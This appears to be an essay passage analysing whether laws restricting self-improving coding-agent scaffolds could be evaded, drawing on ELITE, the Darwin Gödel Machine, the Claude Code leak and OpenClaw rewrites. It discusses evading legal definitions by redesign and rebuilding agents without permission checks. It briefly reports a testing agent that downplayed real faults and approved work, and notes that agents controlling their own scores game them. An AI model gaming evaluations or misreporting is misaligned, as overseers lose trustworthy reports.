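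Testing seemed necessary until November 2026, when Ren and colleagues published ELITE, which chooses its changes without test scores. In each generation, a model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven improvements, and the agent builds each one as a separate version of the same parent. Automatic checks discard versions that don't compile or load, or that change files they shouldn't. The agent then compares the remaining versions, picks ideas that fit together and rewrites them as a single new version, which must pass a stricter check before replacing the parent.

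In one generation, one of the seven versions made the command-line tool report when a command had failed, and another let it read very long output without hanging. The merged version did both. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, the first check rejected 7 of 48 candidates, six of them by mistake and the seventh because it had edited files outside the permitted area.

Ren and colleagues, some of whom work at KAUST, also reran the Darwin and Huxley systems from the same starting agent. They used two inexpensive models and 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

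| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: score | time | cost | Qwen-3.7-Plus: score | time | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | – | – | 33.3% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 43.2 h | $45 | 50.0% | 48.3 h | $125 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 15.7 h | $30 | 48.3% | 19.7 h | $90 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 4.9 h | $8 | 45.6% | 7.4 h | $20 |

On DeepSeek, the three systems' scores are within two problems of one another, so they differ mainly in the test runs and hours they needed. The older systems each used about 800 test runs, and ELITE used none. The hours depend partly on settings, since the Darwin system edited one agent at a time while the Huxley system had 20 parallel workers. ELITE still needs its automatic checks. Without them, its average over three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

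### Running an evolved agent with a different model

If these gains were just adjustments to one model's quirks, the technique and the agents it produces would matter little to people using other models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over by taking the best agent from the SWE-bench run, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and running it with other models on 200 problems. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The evolved agent did better with both models, but the gain was about four times as large with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

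Later tests support the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues swapped scaffolds between DeepSeek and Qwen, and the scaffold ELITE had evolved with DeepSeek beat both rivals' scaffolds on all three benchmarks when run with Qwen. Liu and colleagues moved the scaffold that had evolved with the small Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot. The scaffold doesn't account for all of that score, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is already a strong model, nearly level with Claude Opus 5 on Vals AI's bug-fixing table.

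These tests don't support the reply, because they moved only a finished scaffold (Σ in the earlier notation), which is a set of files, from one model to another. The procedure that made the scaffold ran once, with the first model, and was not used afterwards. If the files improve models that didn't help make them, the files are valuable on their own, and that is a reason to restrict files.

Evidence that the technique has value of its own has to come from running it again from other starting points, and that evidence is decent. The Darwin system improved its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus. ELITE also improved mini-SWE-agent, the minimal agent that the futility argument relies on, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. In ten rounds the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, with smaller gains on two benchmarks not used in the run.

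The baseline in that last test looks low, however. Before any changes, Opus 5.5 failed 15 of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. In Vals AI's ranking, the older Opus 5 failed only 15 of all 500 with the same kind of minimal agent. Tighter limits on time or output may explain the gap. If so, part of the gain may come from overcoming limits that most users wouldn't face.

Evidence that the improvements generalize is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, though Polyglot played no part in its evolution. In the DeepSeek reruns, the Darwin system gained 26.7 points on SWE-bench Pro but lost 0.7 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 on Polyglot. The Huxley system gained about a point on each. Ren and colleagues scored both systems on the same 60 problems that steered their evolution. ELITE, which evolved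 without access to test results, gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on the two outside benchmarks, or about five and three problems out of 50.

The 2026 starting agent had the same clumsy whole-file editor as the 2025 one, but it scored 64% on Polyglot with DeepSeek, compared with 14% for the older agent with o3-mini. Perhaps the newer model coped with the clumsy editor, so the test-driven systems had fewer general faults to repair and were more likely to make changes that suited only their 60 problems. The results of one ELITE variant, which tested all seven versions in each round and kept the highest scorer, are consistent with this explanation. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, better than any system in the table, but did worse than ordinary ELITE on both outside benchmarks. Ren and colleagues ran that variant only once.

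### Writing a technique into law

The procedure does produce gains, at least on programming benchmarks, but it is hard to define in a law. A legislature that knew only the Darwin Gödel Machine might forbid agents that edit their own code, score each new version on a benchmark and keep an archive. ELITE would escape that rule because it uses no benchmark scores in its loop and keeps no archive, building only on its current version. A rule without those elements would forbid any agent to edit its own scaffold and use the edited version for the next round. That would cover all six systems, but also any developer whose coding assistant fixes a bug in the assistant's own code. A restricted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the agent doing the editing never changes, would escape even this broad rule, and it still made gains early on.

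A rule that depends on human involvement, as Bengio's proposal does, would spare the developer, but it would also be easy to satisfy formally. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, ten generations produced five new versions, and an ELITE run with DeepSeek took about five hours. Someone could approve five changes in an afternoon without understanding any of them.

A rule on techniques therefore covers regenerated code, but people can still avoid it by redesigning the technique. Between May 2025 and November 2026, researchers found alternatives to the original ways of choosing a parent, diagnosing its failures and testing its children. They were looking for better results, but people trying to stay outside a legal definition would have an easier job, because a redesign that performed slightly worse would serve them just as well.

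### Published methods, secret ones and paid test runs

Anyone who wants to restore a forbidden method has to know what to ask a coding model for. That is easy with these systems, because any of the papers describing them is close to a specification. The pseudocode above takes eight lines. Zhang and colleagues, Robeyns and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues published their code, and Zhang and colleagues also promised the full logs, including every modification in the archive. Ren and colleagues printed the instructions that ELITE gives its model at each stage.

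A short written proposal can also recover much of an improvement. In another ELITE variant, the model wrote its seven proposals and then built them all at once, without testing them separately. This variant averaged 72.1% on the three benchmarks, against 62.7% for the starting agent and 76.1% for the full system. The result comes from a single run, and the model may have found its own proposals easier to carry out than someone else's.

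Restricting the code for published methods therefore achieves little. Restricting publication achieves nothing, because the papers are already out and the underlying idea is much older. Ren and colleagues' survey traces the idea of a system that generates and evaluates modified versions of itself to Schmidhuber's 1987 work.

A user can't ask a coding model for an unpublished method by name, and a request for the best known way to build a self-improving agent will presumably produce something like the systems above, since those are what the model could have learned from. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to think that unpublished techniques gave an advantage in 2025. Their two-week run fell short of the best closed agents. They attribute the gap to elaborate techniques handcrafted by teams of experts, although some of it may have come from the ordinary engineering that goes into a large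 commercial scaffold.

This point favours restricting publication. Any such restriction would have to cover code, because a model can read a released program and describe its method. It would also have to apply to laboratories before they release a paper or repository, because by the time an agency finds a program on a hosting site and bans it, the method is already public.

How long a secret would last is hard to say. Papers on SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine came out about a month apart, and Zhang and colleagues, who built the latter, call SICA concurrent work. Both groups had an agent edit its own code, test the result on programming problems and keep an archive. Both systems soon replaced whole-file editing with finer-grained edits. Simple ideas like these evidently don't stay secret for long, because other groups find them too. Harder ideas might. But a method that only one laboratory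 has found and kept secret leaves no public record, so the published cases probably make rediscovery look easier than it is.

Rewriting an evolved agent from a description doesn't recover what was gained from test runs, because whoever does so starts again from the starting program, Σ₀. For the Darwin Gödel Machine with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 20.0%, and it took two weeks of testing to reach one that scored 50.0%. A restriction on code would therefore remove something that regeneration doesn't immediately restore, if it covered the evolved agents and the logs of their changes. Banning only the starting program would be pointless, because it can be rewritten from a description.

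How much it would remove depends on the price of another run, which is now low. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, a full run cost between $8 and $125. Even with Claude Opus 5, 810 test runs would cost about $1,050 at Vals AI's average of $1.29 per bug-fixing task, plus the cost of the editing. A secret benchmark, a much longer search, or tasks that take days to score would raise the price.

The formula for the loss from a ban, C(θ, Σ_banned) − C(θ, Σ_rewritten), gives a further reason to treat the paid runs as a modest obstacle. Suppose the banned agent is the one the Darwin system evolved with DeepSeek, and the rewritten one is only the starting agent. The ban then lowers the score by 26.7 points on the 60 problems that steered the evolution. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in the evolution, the rewritten agent scores 0.7 points higher. With ELITE's evolved agent, the loss on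 SWE-bench Verified is 9.3 points, and an $8 run would probably recover most of it.

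## The reply that the danger lies in tooling and accumulated engineering

The futility argument and the proposal to ban a procedure both assume that a page of text can convey most of what matters in a scaffold. Many people who build coding agents would dispute this. In Mesh Intelligence's *The Loop Is the Easy Part*, an engineer who studied several open-source agents reports that they all had the same loop and that most of the effort went into the code around it, which detects and repairs the model's mistakes.

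On this view, the loop that a coding assistant can produce isn't very dangerous without the scaffold around it. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes how engineers build that scaffold by adding a rule, check or tool whenever the agent makes a mistake, so that the mistake can't recur. The resulting scaffold reflects one team's history of failures, and "you can't download it", Osmani writes. If so, a ban would remove something that a short request to a model doesn't bring back. The ban's effect would depend on the component, because some are far easier to rebuild than others and some have little to do with danger.

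### Compaction and error recovery

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long jobs exceed it. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built at Meta and Harvard that makes a separate model call when the conversation nears a set length. The call summarizes goals, decisions, unfinished tasks and errors, and the agent keeps recent messages word for word. With Claude Sonnet 4, compaction and a store of working notes together raised the score on 100 programming tasks from 42.0% to 48.6%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was less than one percentage point. The comparison used only tasks that the agent could also finish without compaction, so it probably understates the benefit on very long jobs.

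Basic compaction is easy to rebuild. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the usual methods, which are to shorten long tool outputs, drop repeated readings of the same file, and compress old events more than recent ones. A coding model could work from that description. Predicting what a later step will need is harder. The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* avoids this prediction by storing the complete record outside the context window, where the model can retrieve any part of it.

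Error recovery takes longer to get right. To change a line, many agents have the model output the old text and the new text, and the scaffold searches the file for the old text. The model often gets a space or an indent wrong when copying the old text. According to Mesh Intelligence, the open-source agent Aider tries four kinds of match, from exact to approximate, and made nine times as many editing errors with the lenient matching turned off. But lenient matching can silently change a similar passage elsewhere in the file.

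*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes error recovery on a larger scale at Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's scaffold sorts failed tool calls by cause and raises an alarm when a tool fails more often than usual for a given model. Every week an automated job searches the logs for new faults and opens repair tickets. In one concentrated effort, the team cut unexpected failures by a factor of ten. A coding assistant will put some error handling into any agent it writes, but it has no logs of the errors that agent's scaffold will produce in use.

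Some repairs are small once someone has found them. When an edit fails in the Confucius agent, the scaffold returns the closest matching passage, with an instruction to correct the request instead of overwriting the file. An automated process refined the wording of this message over repeated tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools refined in this way scored 51.0%, against 44.0% for plain ones. Anyone who has read the message can paste it into another agent without running the tests needed to produce it.

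### Permissions, sandboxes and outside services

Permission checks are short and well documented. Before a tool runs, a typical scaffold checks whether the tool exists, the request is well formed, the file is inside the project, and the user has to approve. Osmani also recommends scripts that block destructive commands. None of this adds to what an agent can do. Someone rebuilding a banned agent could leave the checks out, which would save work and make the agent more dangerous.

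A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent runs commands, so that its mistakes do no damage outside it. One sandbox is easy to set up with standard tools, and the open-source agent OpenHands runs in one. Running many is much harder. Anthropic first put the conversation record, the agent's loop and the sandbox in a single container, and lost the session whenever the container failed. Its engineers then separated the three, so that if the loop crashes, a new copy can read the record and continue from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the model receives an error and can request another. This engineering mostly solves the problems of a company with many customers, because one person running a few agents at home can restart them by hand.

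Connections to outside services are small programs that pass requests to a database or an email account, for example. A coding model can write one but can't supply the account or the password. Anthropic keeps passwords in a store that the sandbox can't reach, because otherwise a malicious instruction hidden in a file could lead the agent to reveal them. Adding connections can also make a model worse at choosing the right one. Mesh Intelligence cites a study in which models picked the right tool over 90% of the time from fewer than 30 tools, and much less often from larger sets.

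### Memory and skill libraries

Long-term memory can be as simple as a text file that the scaffold adds to the prompt at the start of each session. The hard part is choosing what goes into it. As Anthropic puts it, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering "before it knows what's next".

Measured gains from memory are small so far. Wong and colleagues had their agent take notes on 151 tasks, then repeat them with the notes. The score rose from 53.0% to 54.4%, or about two tasks, and the agent used 11% fewer tokens. Repeating identical tasks ought to be the easiest case for memory. Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that turning memory on made no difference in many scenarios of PAST-Bench, which tests whether stored experience helps with later jobs.

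Skill libraries are collections of instructions for particular jobs, which the scaffold loads only when needed. Models can regenerate the generic skills, but not one that records a company's conventions and past failures, because that information isn't in their training data. Such a skill may be of little use outside the company, though.

Some agents now build their own tooling. Pi, a coding agent that Schmid describes, comes with four tools and a short prompt, and can write more tools and load them while it runs. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team spent five months on a product for which the company's Codex agent wrote every line, including the tests and internal tooling, in an estimated tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. So accumulated engineering doesn't have to come from human programmers, but this project still took five months, and people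 directed it.

### The evaluator

Wong and colleagues first built the Confucius agent by something close to regeneration. They gave another agent a general description of a coding assistant, and it produced the tools, prompts and configuration, then revised them repeatedly against what they call a production-grade test set until performance stopped rising. Although anyone can write such a description, few people have a test set of that kind to revise against.

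In a self-modifying agent the evaluator matters even more, because it decides which edits survive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried doing without one. They had three models revise a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using records of earlier attempts that did not show whether the attempts had succeeded. The average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. When the models instead kept the original scaffold, made five separate attempts at each task and picked the best, the average was 72.3%. When Wang and colleagues supplied test results, the revised scaffolds scored about two points above the original but showed little advantage on new tasks. Revision helped much more in puzzle games that give detailed feedback as the agent plays, beating repeated attempts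 by 80% on one set.

ELITE improved its scaffold without test scores, which seems to contradict this. But its model looked for faults in the agent's source code, whereas the models in the Terminal-Bench experiment had to infer them from attempts without knowing which had succeeded. ELITE also started from an agent with an obvious fault, and it still needed its automatic checks. A crude evaluator is probably enough for fixing plain defects, but improving a scaffold that already works takes a better one.

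Language models make poor evaluators at first. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent plans an application, a second writes it and a third tests it. In early runs the testing agent found real faults, then argued that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that a person would not have made, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable. When asked to build a video game maker, a single agent working without the planner and tester made one in which the game didn't respond to the player. The full system produced a playable game, at over 20 times the cost.

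The rewritten instructions captured one person's standard of good work. A coding model can write an evaluator's code, but someone has to know what the evaluator should reward. That is trivial when the goal is already a number, such as the prediction score in autoresearch. It is harder for ordinary software, because tests can pass for the wrong reasons. Mesh Intelligence describes a sorting program that passes a test even though it sorts each line by its first field and ignores the rest.

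Companies with many users have evaluators that nobody can regenerate. Cursor tracks how much of its agent's code is still in the user's project after fixed periods, uses a model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied, and runs competing versions of its scaffold side by side. Someone working alone would have to rely on public benchmarks, which self-modifying agents tend to overfit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks. Public benchmarks can still help an agent improve. Schmid mentions an agent that edited a scaffold for 17 hours and raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks the model Kimi K3 solved from 69 to 79 out of 89, though that gain was measured on the benchmark itself.

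### Training a model inside its own scaffold

A developer can also fit the model to the scaffold by training its weights while it works inside that scaffold. A copy of the code would then be less useful with any other model.

Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua of OpenAI as writing that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", which Willison calls the first such acknowledgment he had seen from an OpenAI insider. According to a company post that Willison also quotes, Cursor trained its own model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it use the tools of Cursor's scaffold. Heule and Katz report that OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, while Anthropic trains its own to replace one string with another. They add that either kind of model can use the other format but then needs more reasoning and makes more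 mistakes, though they don't say how many more.

In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), much of what a smaller open model learned in one scaffold carried over to others. The model was trained in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and improved by 13.5 points there, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two scaffolds it had not encountered. The untrained model had also scored lower in those two, at 11.4% and 12.2% compared with 32.5% in ZeroClaw. The relative gains were therefore closer, at 42% in ZeroClaw and 29% and 38% in the other two.

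Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models either in one fixed scaffold or in 18 varied ones, then tested them in Claude Code, which neither model had used in training. Training in one scaffold raised the score in 10 of 12 comparisons, and training in 18 did better than training in one every time. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single scaffold picks up that scaffold's format for tool requests, the layout of its conversation history, and its cues for when to reflect or stop.

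Neither Chua nor Heule and Katz give a figure for how much of the quality of Codex or Claude Code comes from this matching, so its contribution remains conjecture. Raschka suspects that a leading open-weight model in a similar scaffold could perform about as well as the commercial products, but calls the idea speculative. Osmani believes that training models and scaffolds together causes overfitting, but reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in a custom scaffold, so the scaffold a model trained in isn't necessarily its best one. Scaffold improvements can also carry over between models, as ELITE's did. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%.

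How well a scaffold fits a model can also depend on a detail that a rewrite might miss. In Cursor's (2025) internal tests, GPT-5-Codex did 30% worse when the scaffold failed to pass the model's intermediate reasoning back to it at the next step, a problem that is simple to fix once it is known.

Training puts the habits into the weights, which matters for a ban on code. Someone who writes a new scaffold for the same commercial model keeps those habits if the tool formats are right, and OpenAI publishes the Codex scaffold anyway. People who pair the copied code with a different model lose them.

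Training can even make the scaffold unnecessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "harness distillation", in which developers train a model using an elaborate scaffold, then run it in a simple one. The naive version fails because the model keeps requesting tools that the simple scaffold lacks. In one chemistry test, that version left the score at 12%. Where distillation works, banning the elaborate scaffold later would not remove what the model learned from it.

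### Components that developers removed

Sceptics can answer that much of this engineering is temporary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up jobs too early as its context window filled up, which developers call "context anxiety". Compaction wasn't enough to fix this, so Anthropic's scaffold cleared the window at intervals and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, and the resets became "dead weight". The engineer who built the planning and testing system then stopped dividing the work into short sprints, because Opus 4.6 could work for over two hours without them.

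Cursor's scaffold changed in a similar way. In late 2024 it loaded a map of the project's folders in advance, showed the model any new code errors after every edit, returned extra lines when the model requested too few from a file, and capped the number of tool calls per turn. Heule and Katz write that these measures are "mostly long gone". The engineer at Mesh Intelligence is relying on the same trend and has left lenient matching out of a new agent, expecting models to get better at reproducing text exactly.

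These removals help the futility argument, since a regenerated scaffold can leave out parts the next model won't need without loss. But it isn't obvious in advance which parts those are. The Anthropic engineer first cut the scaffold back radically and couldn't match its earlier performance. He or she found out which parts mattered only by removing one component at a time.

The removed components compensated for weaknesses in a model. Better models don't remove the need for a sandbox or a password store, and Anthropic keeps passwords out of reach partly because Claude keeps getting smarter. The evaluator has also remained useful, at least on hard jobs. When the engineer had Opus 4.6 build a music production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. For tasks well within the model's ability, though, it had become unnecessary overhead.

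The engineer concludes that the space of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves towards harder tasks. Osmani agrees, and expects new work on memory that lasts for days and on coordinating several agents. Both build scaffolds, and this is a prediction, but the examples so far fit it.

### What a rule could cover

If the scarce parts are evaluators, tools and training environments, a legislature could try to restrict those. Test suites are the hardest to single out because nearly every serious software project has one, and SWE-bench is built from such suites. The restriction would have to depend on whether someone was using the tests to choose an agent's changes to itself. Cursor already uses its tests to choose between versions of its scaffold, and agents write some of the fixes.

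Tool collections and skill libraries are just as ordinary. A connection that lets an agent query a database is the same program whether the agent is preparing a sales report or testing a new version of itself. Restricting sandboxes would be counterproductive, since it would push people to run agents without them.

Training environments, which are collections of automatically scored tasks that a model practises on, make a better target. Using them takes training hardware that most people don't have. Bai and colleagues used about 13,500 tasks, but their models had only 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, compared with Ergo's 1.1 trillion, so a threshold aimed at the largest training runs would miss this kind of work. Any developer would also use the same tasks, such as editing files in a folder, to train or test an office assistant.

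A rule of conduct forbidding agents to edit the tests used to judge their own changes would be easier to write. Schmid argues that a system that controls its own score will get very good at appearing to improve, and notes that every convincing result so far has kept the score outside the agent's control. The rule would restrain very little, because developers whose systems work already follow it.

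Regulators could also require the few companies that hold large private test sets and usage data to protect this material from theft, or to report when they use it to let agents modify themselves. These companies already have commercial reasons to keep it secret. Such a rule would cover parts that a coding assistant can't regenerate, but it would not cover open-source scaffolds, including any on a list of banned programs.

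## Whether coding models can rebuild a scaffold

In early 2026, developers used coding models to rebuild two well-known agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Nobody had banned either program on safety grounds, but one developer wanted to keep a program's workings available while its owner was trying to get the code off the internet. That is about as close as real events have come to the sceptic's scenario of a ban followed by a rewrite.

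### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code through npm, a public registry for downloading software. Users normally receive only the finished program, but this update also contained a debugging file. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive of the full source code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed it, and within hours people had put copies of the code on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site.

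Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak exposed about 500,000 lines of code (Σ) in roughly 1,900 files, but not the weights (θ) of any Claude model. Anyone who wanted to run the code still had to pay for access to a Claude model or connect a different one.

The files included features that Anthropic had built but not released. Axios reported that one would let Claude review its latest session for possible improvements and carry what it learned into later conversations. Because stored memory is part of Σ, a law against agents that modify their scaffolds might have covered Claude Code.

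Anthropic used copyright law to get the copies removed. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can send a hosting site a notice, and the site has a strong incentive to remove the material without waiting for a court. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that Anthropic's notice disabled about 8,100 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). Many were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. The repository named in the notice belonged to the same network of linked copies, or forks, as Anthropic's own. Some press accounts, such as heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, report 8,100 separate requests, but a statement quoted in Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak with 8000 Copyright Takedowns* describes a single notice. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew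 the notice for everything except the named repository and 96 forks.

For every repository Anthropic meant to remove, GitHub had therefore disabled more than 80 others. A year earlier, GitHub had applied an Anthropic notice to an entire network of 438 repositories, because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic alleged that all or most of the forks infringed (GitHub, 2025). An agency with a list of banned programs could use the same process to remove copies quickly, but it would probably remove a lot of legitimate code too.

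### Claw Code's first four days

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, woke at 4 a.m. on the day of the leak and, according to the first README of Claw Code (2026), rewrote the core features in Python and published the result before sunrise. Jin used OpenAI's Codex through software that has several Codex agents review code in parallel and keeps them working until the work passes a check. According to Slashdot (2026), the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

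If one company's models had refused requests like Jin's, it would have changed little unless its competitors' models had refused as well. Anthropic had good reason to want the rewrite stopped, but Jin didn't need its models. Besides Codex, Jin had free credit for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and said that it "greatly helped", Jenkins reports.

The result wasn't a clean-room rewrite in the strict sense, though the README calls it one. Jin had studied the leaked code, and the session began with reading how it was organised. The repository also contained the leaked files at first.

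O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* says that a developer had an AI tool rewrite "the entire thing" before breakfast, but the README for the Python version of Claude Code describes something much smaller. The main source folder held eight Python files, including one that listed the original's commands, another that listed its tools, and a main program that printed a summary of the port's progress. The README says that the Python version had less working code than the original and couldn't fully replace it. So by morning, a very experienced user with a good coding model had mostly an inventory of Claude Code.

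The next version was more substantial and was written in Rust, a fast compiled language. The project kept reports on how closely the port matched the original. On 1 April, *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the Rust code with a developer's local copy of Claude Code's source, which takedown notices could not remove. The port already had an agent loop, saved sessions, compaction and a connection to Anthropic's models. It also had 19 tools, including ones for running commands, editing files and starting sub-agents.

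The port lacked most of what surrounds that core. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, which are scripts that run before or after a tool call and can block it. The port read users' hook settings but never ran the hooks. It had no plugins, only 15 typed commands compared with far more in the original, and none of the original's logic for running several tools at once and cancelling the rest when one fails. Its default setting also appears to have given the agent full access to the user's machine, at the developer's request.

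Two days later, Claw Code's *Parity Status* (2026) counted 48,599 lines of Rust, 40 tools and 292 commits (saved sets of changes) by three authors since 31 March. The line count is about a tenth of Claude Code's. At the price of $25 per million output tokens assumed earlier, writing out those lines once would cost about $12, but *Parity Status* gives no figure for the team's spending on drafts and debugging.

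The number of tools makes the port look more complete than it was. The tool for asking the user a question returned a placeholder, and the one for triggering remote jobs did nothing. The scheduling tools kept a list of jobs, but no scheduler ran them. Other tools recorded requests that the program never passed on to outside software. The team had also not finished the code for shortening long outputs, counting tokens accurately or matching the original's compaction. People who stress accumulated engineering would expect a quick rewrite to miss small repairs like these.

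The report contradicts itself about the checks on dangerous shell commands, one of the more important parts. Its summary says the team had merged all nine planned pieces of work into the main version, but it later says the 1,004-line module with these checks was still on a separate branch and the main version ran commands through a 283-line file. Claude Code has 18 modules for this job.

The team tested the agent on ten scripted scenarios, using a stand-in for Anthropic's server that gave fixed replies. The tests checked, for example, that the agent could read a file and that it refused to write one without permission. They could not show whether the port would fix as many bugs as Claude Code with the same model, and neither report gives a benchmark score. So in the best-documented case, we don't know how much capability the rewrite lost.

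The file list in UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* (2026) shows that by 16 April the parity report had not changed since 3 April, although work on other files had continued. In June the project had 1,680 commits, and its README called it "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch". The README recommended two other agents to people who wanted to get work done, and said that agents now developed and maintained Claw Code without human intervention. The project was popular anyway, with more than 193,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). At least one fork, Gi, advertises that it can ask the user questions interactively, which the April version of Claw Code could not do.

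This outcome gives some support to both sceptics and defenders of scaffold engineering. The program existed within days, and it ran, since the June README explains how to build and start it. But after more than two months of work, its maintainers didn't recommend it. They may have lost interest once they had better agents, in which case the result is weak evidence of how close a determined team could have come.

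### Copyright covers the text of a program

Copyright law explains why Claw Code stayed online while the copies of Claude Code came down. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that copyright protects code as written. Someone who reads a program, works out how it functions and writes something similar generally doesn't infringe. To protect the function itself, a company needs a patent, which takes much longer to get.

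Jenkins is less sure that Claw Code is safe. Traditional clean-room teams kept the programmers who studied the old program physically apart from those who wrote the new one, but Jin used one set of agents in one session to do both. Jenkins thinks the result is probably a derivative work (an adaptation of the original), but notes that the question is legally untested. The copyright in Claude Code itself is also in doubt, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it and US law requires a human author.

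These uncertainties would not matter under a safety law that defined forbidden programs by what they do. Such a law would apply to Claw Code as readily as to Claude Code. An inspector could easily have found Claw Code, because its repository was very popular and the README described it as an agent scaffold. Anthropic's notice did not reach the rewrite because it could cover only text.

So the episode is good evidence against a ban that works like copyright takedowns, by listing programs and removing copies, but poor evidence against a ban on what the code does. Such a ban would still have to avoid covering ordinary coding assistants, and it would be harder to enforce against people who, unlike Jin, kept their rewrites private.

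### Four rewrites of OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own machine and connects to chat apps. Its code was public from the start, so people who disliked something about it could study it and write their own assistant. OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026) examined four such rewrites as they stood on 26 March. Each team had a different complaint about OpenClaw, and each wrote a new program instead of modifying a copy of it.

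HKUDS, the research lab at the University of Hong Kong that developed *nanobot* (2026), thought OpenClaw was too big to understand. The lab claims that nanobot provides the core functions with 99% fewer lines, and includes a script for checking the count. When OSSInsight ran the script, it counted 5,551 lines in the core, including about 3,560 for the agent code and its tools. Connections to chat apps and model providers, the command-line interface and the skills added more than 25,000. The whole program had roughly 30,000 lines, about 89% fewer than the more than 270,000 in the equivalent parts of OpenClaw.

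The core has also been growing. An early README of nanobot (2026), a project promoted for its small size, gave the core's length as about 4,000 lines. If that count covered the same folders, the core grew by more than a third within weeks.

ZeroClaw's developers, who describe themselves as students and members of the Harvard, MIT and Sundai.Club communities, wanted an assistant that could run on a $10 circuit board. They wrote more than 270,000 lines of Rust, about as many as OpenClaw has for the same scope. A rewrite can use far less memory than the original and still take as much code. ZeroClaw also has parts that its team seems to have designed for itself. In its memory, for instance, the relevance of a stored note halves every seven days:

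adjusted score = score × 2^(−age in days / 7)

A note from two weeks ago counts a quarter as much as a new one, while notes marked as core keep their full weight. A rewrite like this can become a different scaffold with its own strengths. A formula for the "loss" from a ban doesn't capture this well, because the loss could be negative.

The most direct claim that a model did the rewriting comes from Sipeed, a Chinese hardware company. *PicoClaw* says that the company built its Go version in one day and released it on 9 February. It also says that the AI agent "drove the architecture migration and code optimization", and that an agent generated 95% of the core code, which people then reviewed and refined. Sipeed doesn't say which model it used or how much direction people gave the model.

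The word "migration" suggests that the agent started from something. In March the README of PicoClaw (2026) described the program as inspired by nanobot and "refactored from the ground up in Go", and refactoring normally means reorganising existing code. The later README uses "rebuilt" and states that PicoClaw isn't a fork of anything. From the two versions, I think the agent probably had nanobot's design in front of it, and perhaps its code, which would make this closer to translation than to writing from general knowledge.

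The one-day version was also much less developed than the present program. *Deep-Dive DD-17*, a weak source because it is a set of unsigned course notes, counts about 218,000 lines in 868 files in the present program, with a small agent loop surrounded by much more code for connections and services. Sipeed still warns against using PicoClaw in production before version 1.0 because it may have unresolved security problems.

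| Program | Language | Lines of code | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | TypeScript | about 500,000 | all the leaked source |
| Claw Code | Rust | 48,599 | the port on 3 April |
| OpenClaw | TypeScript | over 270,000 | the parts comparable to nanobot |
| nanobot | Python | 5,551 | the core |
| nanobot | Python | about 30,000 | the whole program |
| ZeroClaw | Rust | over 270,000 | the whole program |
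| PicoClaw | Go | about 218,000 | the whole program, by the unsigned notes |

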